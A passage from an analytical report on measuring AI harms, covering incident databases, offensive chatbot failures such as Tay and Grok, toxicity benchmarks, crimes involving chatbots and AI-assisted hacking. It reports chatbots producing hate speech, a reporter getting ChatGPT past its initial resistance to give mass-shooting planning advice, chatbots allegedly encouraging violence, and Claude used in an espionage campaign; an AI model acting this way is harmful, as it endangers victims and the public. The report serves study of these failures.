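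The last few figures overlap. When AI-generated falsehoods reached a court, the researchers usually recorded both hallucination and improper use, because a model had generated the false material and a person had submitted it unchecked. Adding the 56 and the 23 would therefore count some cases of overreliance twice.

The figures don't show that malicious use of language models causes three or four times as much harm as their mistakes, because much of the malicious use involved deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), which did not require a chatbot. Criminals used cloned voices to steal from companies, and fake pornography humiliated people who had never used the software.

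Text systems were responsible for 219 of the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues don't break down every failure by type of system, but they report that hallucination was prevalent among text systems, whereas malicious use led in every other category. Even if all 56 hallucinations came from text systems, they would make up 26% of the text incidents, well short of a majority. That would still be more than twice their share of the whole collection, so hallucinations probably account for a much larger share of incidents among chatbots than among all systems.

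Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, where the victim was usually the user. They think generative AI has changed who gets hurt. Deepfakes again explain part of the difference, since the person shown in a fake video is almost never the one who made it. When the victims were users or developers, the most frequent failure was hallucination, as one would expect from overreliance.

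When a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, the study's researchers assumed the worst case and recorded that. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the wrong decision, but the researchers coded it as wrong and assumed that she had suffered significant harm. This is a reasonable way to study what kinds of harm AI could do, but it makes the study's totals less useful as evidence of actual harm, because some of the 499 incidents include harm that the researchers only assumed.

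RealHarm (2025) is a narrower collection that comes closer to the text-only view. It reviewed more than 700 incidents and produced 136 examples of conversations with language models, considering harm from the point of view of the company that had deployed the model. Misinformation was the most common type of failure, and damage to the company's reputation was the most common harm. Reputational damage is easy to document, but it is little evidence of whether a customer was hurt. The small number of examples also shows how rarely an incident report includes a usable conversation, which is needed to prove what a chatbot wrote.

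Hoffmann's 2025 study of mechanisms, which also draws on AIID, describes six routes to harm. Three are intentional: building a harmful system, misusing an ordinary one, and attacking a system to make it misbehave. The other three are unintentional: the AI fails, the people supervising it fail, or a system that works as designed does damage because of where someone has deployed it. Many cases of overreliance combine an AI failure with a human one, as when the AI gives a false answer and the person responsible for checking it doesn't, so counting only one kind of failure would miss part of the cause.

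### The latest batch, case by case

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, arranges the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Robots, vehicles and physical safety | 18 | 12% |
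| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

None of the ten groups covers hateful or abusive text, which was the main early worry about language models. The offensive material that does appear is mostly sexual images. Text may still offend readers every day without anyone filing a report, and slurs from chatbots no longer get much news coverage.

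The 19 errors in formal records are the largest group that consists mainly of overreliance. Eleven of them concern papers or decisions in courts and tribunals. The other eight include a government policy paper with fictitious references and a graduation ceremony at which a name-reading system skipped some of the graduates. In another, a newspaper removed an opinion article over undisclosed AI use, which is overreliance only if the article was wrong.

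The chatbot group mixes several kinds of harm. Judging by their titles, five of the 11 cases involve violence or stalking in which a chatbot allegedly or reportedly played a part. Three involve a suicide, a suicide attempt or a killing linked to a chatbot, two of them after delusions. One is about a child's exposure to sexual and violent content, and one is about a chatbot that allegedly discouraged a man from seeking medical care. The eleventh involves an AI-generated video and, as far as its title shows, no chatbot. Only one case is plainly about advice that a person followed in good faith, so the 7% figure does not measure the share of harm due to bad advice.

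Atherton warns that the sizes of these groups don't measure how often each harm happened. For example, after reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, he searched local coverage for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents of political influence. Without them the group would have 11 entries, the same as the chatbot group. Someone who saw only the total might think that political manipulation was surging.

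The dates cause a similar problem. More than a third of the 148 incidents happened before 2026, including nine of the 11 in the chatbot group. They entered the database in mid-2026 because an editor processed them then or a lawsuit had brought them to light. A chart by date of entry would show a burst of chatbot harm in the summer of 2026, even though the harm mostly took place in 2024 and 2025.

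The next quarter's numbers have the same weakness. Several late-July cases involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) missed Atherton's cut-off and went into the following batch, which accounts for part of the jump after July.

### The cases that never arrive

An incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and tells a journalist or an editor. The share of each type of harm in the database depends on these steps as well as on how often the harm happens:

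recorded cases = actual cases × P(noticed) × P(reported, given noticed) × P(admitted, given reported)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots contribute to 10 violent attacks and to 10,000 cases of sickness from bad health advice. Police and reporters investigate the attacks closely, so a database records 5 of them. Most of the sick people never suspect the chatbot, so it records only 2 of the 10,000 cases. The database then contains more attacks than cases of sickness, although sickness was a thousand times as common. The attacks may still matter more because they are worse, but readers can't tell that from the counts either.

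Li and colleagues think that sensational harms that the public readily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, may be overreported. They expect problems that companies find during design and testing to be underreported, because companies often have no duty or incentive to publish them. People also hide their use of AI at school and at work when it isn't allowed, so they will not usually report the errors that result, such as a false figure in a budget.

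Legal errors are probably prominent in these databases partly because they are more likely to be discovered and made public. Opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes in court filings, and a judge may describe a false citation in a public order. A false citation in a private letter or a school essay might never be discovered. Court cases are evidence that people submit false material without checking it, but not that lawyers are worse at checking than accountants or nurses.

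Slow harms are even less likely to be recorded. AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss damage that builds up over months. A person who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, for example, has no specific date to report. Li and colleagues list loss of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation among these slow harms, and suggest that they may fall largely on users themselves. If so, the finding that most victims had never used the system is partly a result of how the databases define an incident.

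Incident databases are therefore likely to overstate deliberate, dramatic harm compared with overreliance, and to overstate the kinds of overreliance that leave a public record compared with those that don't. Atherton himself describes AIID's record as a fraction of reality that depends on what gets reported.

Expert judgment is an alternative to incident databases, but the two don't agree well. A 2026 analysis of security risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, compared experts' rankings with rankings based on incidents. The kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.20, at the border between "slight" and "fair". Experts may be worrying about attacks that seldom happen, or the attacks may be happening without being reported. The comparison doesn't show which, because neither ranking is based on a full count of attacks.

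AIID's founders modeled it on aviation databases. The US aviation authority's database combines flight logs with expert investigations, while AIID relies mostly on public accounts. Aviation also has a good measure of exposure to risk, the number of miles that passengers fly. Adjusted for those miles, deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to AIID's explanation of its own definition. Without that adjustment, growth in air travel would hide much of the improvement.

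AIID does not measure how much people use chatbots. Its total could double because chatbots had become twice as dangerous, or because twice as many people were using them at the same risk to each. The OECD compares incidents with all AI news, but a month with many stories about AI company results would lower the share of incidents even if the risk had not changed. Estimating the risk per conversation would require a count of all conversations, including those that went well.

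## Offensive output in public failures and laboratory tests

Hateful text rarely appears in the latest incident records, so most of the evidence about it comes from laboratory tests and a few chatbots that failed in public. Researchers know how many prompts they sent in a test, so they can calculate how often a model produces hateful text, which isn't possible with the incident databases. The public failures exposed real readers to such text, and they show that a chatbot can go wrong because of its users, its training data or its maker's instructions.

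### Users who asked for abuse

Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 as a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds. Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but admitted that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it repeated what they said and added it to its vocabulary.

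Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That total includes harmless tweets, so it doesn't measure how many were abusive or how many people read the abusive ones.

Ten years later, users simply asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, describes replies full of profanities about Islam and Hinduism. Another reply falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 people died. Some requests got no answer, so Grok may have had a partial filter. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and the posts that Sky News flagged soon disappeared. Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*,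 reports that an X executive told British MPs there had been "some unacceptable responses".

That same week, according to Swissinfo, a Swiss pensioner asked Grok to "roast" the country's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, in sexualised language and shared the result on X. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult (Reuters, *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*, 2026), and prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation.

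Unlike a private conversation with a chatbot, Grok's replies on X are public, so the minister or a bereaved family can read them.

### Private messages as training data

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021 it caused an outcry by using racist, homophobic and ableist language, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

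Iruda's developer, ScatterLab, built the chatbot from about 9.4 billion sentences that some 600,000 people had written on KakaoTalk, a messaging service. ScatterLab had collected them through two of its other apps, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. These messages are a likely source of the chatbot's slurs, because people write things to friends that they would never publish. The regulator's ruling concerned privacy and did not address where the slurs came from.

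The best-documented victims of this offensive chatbot are the people whose messages were used to build it, rather than the people it insulted. The regulator ordered ScatterLab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and some of it, including names, later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Verdict. Users also sued over the use of their messages. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

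### Instructions from the company

On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated Grok. Over the next 16 hours the chatbot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when nobody had asked for such content. xAI then disabled it and apologised. The company said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to repeat hate speech already in the thread.

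Musk offered two other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he complained of "too much garbage" in the underlying model, which he had spent hours trying to correct through instructions, according to Maginative.

All three explanations could be true, since a model trained on extremist text can reproduce it, and both instructions and users can make that more likely. The instructions best explain the timing, because the offensive output followed the update. However, xAI itself ran the experiments that support this explanation.

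xAI's repair didn't end the problem. That November, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. The post stayed up for three days and had more than a million views, according to Israel National News. Grok later posted a correction, PBS reported. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to a wider case in which they are pursuing Musk and X, as FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X* describes. This was again an extremist reply to an extremist, which is the pattern that xAI said it had fixed in July. Either the fix was incomplete or the instructions had never been the whole cause.

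*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) describes an August 2026 failure of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. Following up a complaint on Reddit, Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African". The answer advised them to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe, and added that being alone with someone is a concern only if you feel threatened. They got similar advice about Indians. The software may have interpreted "I'm alone with" as a call for help, but that would excuse the answer only if every nationality got the same warning. The answer contained no slurs, so a filter that looks for abusive words would not have blocked it.

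### How researchers score offensive text

The classic laboratory test is from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, who measured how easily the models of the time slipped into abuse:

1. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, with equal numbers from four levels of toxicity, and cut each one in half.
2. They had a model complete the first half of each sentence 25 times.
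3. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored every completion from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
4. For each prompt they recorded the highest of the 25 scores, and whether any score reached 0.5.

Averaging over all the prompts gives two results:

expected maximum toxicity = average of each prompt's highest score

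toxicity probability = share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more

RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) tested language models by sampling 25 completions of each prompt and scoring their toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automated classifier. When the prompts were not themselves toxic, GPT-3 produced at least one completion scoring 0.5 or higher for 50% of them, and the highest score for each prompt averaged 0.52. With toxic prompts, these figures rose to 87% and 0.75.

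It would be easy to misread the 50% as meaning that half of GPT-3's completions were toxic. If each completion has a chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each completion has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion is 22% in 25 tries and 63% in 100. GPT-3's 50% corresponds to a chance of only about 2.7% per completion if every prompt is equally risky. If some prompts are riskier than others, the average chance per completion is higher, but the published scores aren't enough to calculate by how much. Toxic sentences also made up a far larger share of the test than of the web, so its results aren't rates for ordinary use.

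The worst toxicity score rises with the number of samples, because an extra completion can raise the maximum but never lower it. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 completions and 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested passed 0.9 within 1,000 completions.

This affected their own comparison of remedies. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability was 48%. Banning bad words lowered it only to 43%, and further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. PPLM, a method that steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, appeared to work best, at 17%. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers sampled it only 10 times per prompt. By the formula above, plain GPT-2 would have dropped from 48% to about 23% with 10 samples if every prompt were equally risky. Much of PPLM's lead may therefore come from the smaller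 number of samples.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses 10 completions per prompt, so its worst-case scores are not comparable with those from 2020. It also reports the average of all scores, which becomes steadier with more sampling but not higher.

Public failures are also worst cases, because people share the most shocking posts they can find. A chatbot that wrote something vile once in 10,000 posts would have produced nearly ten such posts among Tay's 96,000, enough to cause a scandal despite the very low rate.

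### The classifier's own bias

Every score in these tests depends on the classifier, and Gehman and colleagues warn that such classifiers are biased. They overestimate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", partly because they rely too much on particular words. A developer who trained a model to lower its score could succeed partly by making it avoid a dialect or avoid mentioning gay people, which would make the product worse for some users.

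Perspective was also less reliable on machine-generated text. The researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 passages themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 passages, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

Reliance on particular words causes the opposite mistake as well, since a politely worded prejudice can score close to zero.

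### What current models write

Modern chatbots rarely write anything openly hateful in tests unless someone pushes them to, but they are less consistent in how they respond to hateful claims made by others. In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that leading chatbots were, "without exception", worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post. A Persian speaker who asks about a conspiracy theory may therefore get a worse answer than an English speaker.

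In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for prejudice that becomes visible only across many replies. Most of them work for Giskard, which sells tests of AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults. They have released the stories and their code, so others can check the results.

They had 23 models write short stories in 10 languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as a religion or a level of income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model chose everything else. That made 2,844 stories per model in each language and more than 650,000 altogether. Three language models then read the stories and noted each character's other traits, and the researchers searched for traits that went together unusually often. Their measure was

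lift = share with trait B among characters given trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

If 12% of Jewish characters worked in finance, for example, compared with 4% of all characters, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that also passed a statistical test, which left 1,580 associations. They then asked 247 people in the UK to rate whether these reinforced harmful stereotypes, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

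All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each also produced around 200 harmless ones. Every model disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and three linked women with administrative work. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes helped, but encouraging it to write diverse characters didn't.

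About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A company that tests only in English will miss many of these associations.

These are counts of kinds of association, not of offensive stories. A single story about a Jewish banker is ordinary, and a reader would have to see hundreds of stories to notice the pattern. It is also debatable whether fiction does harm when it matches reality, as stories about female administrators do in the many countries where most administrators are women. However, about 90% of the raters were White and all lived in the UK, so they may have missed insults that people elsewhere would recognise. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimums.

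The models also rated the same associations. Their ratings broadly agreed with the human ones, with a correlation of 0.62, but they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education and employment. Those subjects were also among the most common in the harmful associations, so a model that checks its own stories will be least reliable on subjects where harm often appears.

### Harm beyond the text

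Distress is the most direct harm. GOAL reported that Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough on the day of the disaster, publicly objected to Grok's posts. His reaction is good evidence that the posts hurt someone, but not of how many others felt the same or for how long. In the OECD incident monitor's entry for this episode, *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), the software-generated explanation is that Grok directly caused harm by generating offensive content. This assumes that the content caused harm, which still needs to be shown.

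Most people regard children's exposure to sexual messages as harmful regardless of its later effects. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store after reports that its AI characters had sent such messages to children, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). The reports are allegations, and the 11 million users include adults and children who never received a sexual message. Families have made similar claims against Character.AI in court.

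Unequal treatment would be a more tangible harm, for instance if an employer used a biased model to choose whom to interview. *StereoTales* studied invented characters, so it can't show whether this happens. A model that casts women as assistants might also rank them lower for a manager's job, but testing this would require giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

### Has training solved the problem?

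There is a reasonable case that training and filters have largely solved the problem of offensive text. In 2020, GPT-3 produced toxic text within 25 tries for half of a set of innocuous prompts. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a question-and-answer test of social bias, and news reports of AI discrimination had fallen in 2025. Many of the worst public failures since 2025 also involve a single chatbot, Grok. If engineers still couldn't prevent such failures, Grok's larger competitors would probably have similar ones.

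Critics reply that offensive output has become harder to see. Le Jeune and colleagues found stereotypes in stories written by models that score almost perfectly on BBQ, which tests whether a model can recognise a biased answer. The Persian results and Google's advice about Africans also involve major companies other than xAI. Giskard tested moderation systems on the real failures in its RealHarm collection and found "structural limitations" in their ability to prevent such failures.

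Chatbots have also produced offensive images. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok users made sexualised pictures of real women and minors, at a rate one estimate put at 6,700 an hour, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

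Optimists are mostly right that mainstream chatbots rarely produce open abuse in English unless someone asks for it. Their case is weaker for stereotypes, other languages and images. Even where the methods for preventing offensive output work, a company has to keep using them. xAI said that three lines of old instructions were enough to undo them overnight.

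## Crimes and attacks in which a chatbot was used

The harm from a violent crime is easier to establish than the harm from offensive text, but police struggle to show what part a chatbot played in the crime. Investigators often have the attacker's conversations with the chatbot, while the public usually has to rely on what police, prosecutors and victims' lawyers choose to describe.

### Las Vegas and Florida State University

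On 1 January 2025, a decorated US Army soldier shot himself in the head and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel was barely damaged, Fortune (2025) reported. Police searched the soldier's ChatGPT history and found questions about explosives, ammunition, fireworks and how to buy things anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

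Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this use of AI a "game changer". According to Scripps News, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. They could both be right, because a chatbot can save someone hours of searching even if it only provides public information. McMahill also thought the soldier had probably planned a more damaging attack and that the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the blast. If so, ChatGPT's help wasn't enough for the attack to work as planned.

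In a shooting at Florida State University that April, a gunman killed two people and wounded five or six others (reports differ). The accused, a student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said the chat logs showed Ikner asking about weapons and about when he would encounter the most people on campus.

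The family of one of the people killed also sued OpenAI. CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026) quotes the claim that Ikner and ChatGPT "planned this shooting together". The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed which victims would attract the most national attention, and that Ikner followed its guidance. IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'* reported OpenAI's spokesperson as responding that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime".

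The attorney general and the family are each arguing a position, and each chose which parts of the logs to describe. If the full conversations support the family's account, this case would be much stronger evidence against a chatbot than the Las Vegas case, because the chatbot's answers would have shaped the attack itself.

### Knife attacks in Finland and Israel

A 16-year-old boy attacked three younger girls with a knife at their school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. All three survived. A district court convicted him of three attempted murders, but a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, so he went into involuntary treatment instead of being sentenced. The court ordered him to pay the girls about €39,600. MCAC, an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, gives these details in *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, its summary of Finnish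 reporting.

Finnish police found that he had used AI to make hundreds of searches on subjects including anatomy, school shootings, police procedures and hiding evidence. The claim that he used ChatGPT comes from a manifesto attributed to him, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026). Later court reports refer only to searches "involving AI", which could include an AI search engine. The stabbing and the searches are well established, but it remains unclear what answers he got.

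GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism online, treats the case as part of a worrying trend of extremists using AI. That seems a fair description of how he prepared, but it doesn't show that AI made him more violent or more effective. He wrote that he chose girls because they were "easier targets".

There is even less evidence about an attempted stabbing in Tira, Israel, two months earlier. Prosecutors allege that a 16-year-old entered a police station at night with a knife and tried to attack a Border Police officer, who was reportedly unhurt. Ynetnews' *Israeli teen charged with attempted terror attack after consulting ChatGPT* reports that, according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT to explore methods. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1490* notes that public reports don't establish what ChatGPT replied or whether the reply helped. ChatGPT may have refused, and without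 evidence of its output, the case doesn't reach the first level of proof.

### Palm Springs and later cases

A car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed one person, the suspected bomber Bartkus, and damaged buildings on several blocks in May 2025, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). US prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying Bartkus with a chemical for making explosives.

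News reports leave some doubt about who used an AI chatbot to research explosives. Fox News attributes the searches to Park. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025) account of the criminal complaint, Bartkus was doing research three days before Park came to stay with him. In either case, Park allegedly paid for materials and spent two weeks experimenting with Bartkus in a garage, though no trial has tested the charge. Such help would matter much more to a bomber than a quicker search.

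More cases have since been added to the AI Incident Database. Atherton lists an allegation that ChatGPT reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking and threats against women. He also reports that, before and after the killing of doctoral students at the University of South Florida, someone consulted ChatGPT about concealing bodies. A third case is a killing in Readfield, Maine, in which ChatGPT use was reportedly cited in connection with the attacker's delusions. If ChatGPT fed the delusions but played no part in the attack, the Maine case counts as overreliance. If the Pittsburgh allegation is true, that case counts as dangerous assistance, because the man meant to frighten the women and the chatbot encouraged him.

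In Israel, police arrested a teenager suspected of planning terrorism for ISIS and Hamas. The Jerusalem Post reported that he had allegedly spent hours asking ChatGPT about explosives and had also watched Hamas training videos, so ChatGPT may not have been his only source of instruction.

### Information, planning or encouragement

AI companies usually answer these accusations by pointing out that the information was already public. This is a good defence against the claim that a chatbot supplied a missing fact, since anyone can look up fireworks laws and a student can see for himself when his campus is busy. It is a weaker defence against the claim that a chatbot helped with planning, because a chatbot can also turn public facts into a plan, answer follow-up questions and mention what the user forgot.

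The defence doesn't answer a claim that the chatbot encouraged the user. A search engine may lead a man to a violent forum, but it doesn't generate replies saying that his own anger at a woman is justified. The Pittsburgh and Florida allegations therefore matter more than the Las Vegas search history, even though police have confirmed the latter.

Chatbots can give advice on planning an attack. In April 2026 a Mother Jones reporter opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted at first but gave extensive advice within about 20 minutes, according to the article as excerpted by the AI Incident Database. This is evidence of a hazard, but it can't show what any real attacker received or that the advice would have made an attack worse.

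An attacker's use of a chatbot may also be a coincidence, because people who plan crimes use the same tools as everybody else. If half of adults used chatbots (an invented figure) and chatbots had no effect on violence, about half of attackers would still have a chatbot history. Some of those histories would contain questions about weapons that the attacker would otherwise have typed into a search engine. As more people use chatbots, police will find more such histories even if the number of attacks stays the same.

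The police evidence from Las Vegas is consistent with the chatbot having been used for convenience. The Florida lawsuit alleges that a chatbot helped with planning and gave encouragement. Nobody can properly assess the chatbot's role in the Pirkkala and Tira cases without seeing its answers. None of this evidence shows that an attack would have failed, or would never have happened, without a chatbot.

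### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

Sometimes a company sees an attacker's conversations before the attack. When reporters asked after the Las Vegas explosion whether an agency could have flagged the soldier's questions, McMahill said he didn't believe that capability existed. Less than six months later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence.

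OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". It considered telling the police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

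OpenAI doesn't dispute any of that. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). The dispute is over what the company knew. Families of seven victims sued that month, alleging that about a dozen employees had seen "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and that the company's leaders rejected their advice to contact the police, Courthouse News reported. The families also allege that the shooter opened a second account and continued planning with ChatGPT.

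More families sued OpenAI in September, alleging that officials responsible for its public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the allegation as new. If internal messages support it, the case becomes much worse for OpenAI, because misjudging a threat is easier to excuse than ignoring it to protect the company's image.

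The closest legal precedent in the United States is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company's position is somewhat different. A therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions, and in *Tarasoff* the patient had an identifiable victim in mind. OpenAI's staff were reading text from a stranger, and people also write about shootings for novels and games.

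False alarms are the main practical objection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content and that 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. Its reviewers are very good. They refer 8 of the 10 to the police, and wrongly refer only 1% of the others. The police then receive

8 + (0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 1,008 referrals

and only about 1 in 126 concerns a future attacker. Many people would still accept 1,000 unnecessary police visits for a chance to stop 8 attacks. But those visits can frighten or endanger innocent people, and someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop talking about them if a chatbot might call the police.

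These drawbacks are much smaller when trained staff have read a particular conversation and believe that the person is about to attack. The families claim this happened at OpenAI, and if they're right, it's hard to see a good reason for keeping quiet. The Florida family goes further, arguing that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police may need to investigate a specific plan, according to PBS News. This would mean monitoring every user to find a few dangerous ones, and false alarms would matter much more.

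A referral to the police might not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, since they would have received it eight months before the shooting and would have needed grounds to act. But banning the account without telling anyone was a weak safeguard, because a banned user can open another one.

### The misuse that companies catch

AI companies also use this kind of monitoring to write threat reports on how criminals and governments abuse their models. Early reports were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used its models mostly for research, translation and basic coding. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that hackers were working faster with Gemini but hadn't developed new abilities.

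In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes hallucinated, inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery, which hindered the attackers.

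The 2026 cases are more varied. According to titles in Atherton's list, Google alleged that a group had used Gemini to build fake websites for text-message scams, and accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. Another title describes a ransomware operator as driven by a language model. Ransomware locks up a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.

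Reports like these are better evidence than most news stories about misuse, because the company has the actual conversations. But they can't show how common misuse is, because a company sees only the misuse that its detectors flag on its own service. For instance, the Las Vegas soldier's question about whether fireworks were legal in Arizona looks so innocent that almost no detector would flag it.

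Many attackers also avoid the companies. Some run open models, which anyone can download and use on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they ask. Others buy access through illegal resellers. A company that improves its detectors may report more misuse even if misuse hasn't increased. If it drives criminals to open models, it will report less while the crime continues elsewhere. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a case in which the company caught the criminal makes better publicity than one it learned about from the police.

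### The rise in AI-assisted hacking

Government agencies see attacks from the victims' side, whichever model the attacker used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise mainly to software that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in by themselves. Security testers had built this software to find weaknesses so that system owners could fix them.

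The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". These findings sound contradictory, but a simple formula shows how they fit together:

successful break-ins = targets tried × share of attempts that succeed

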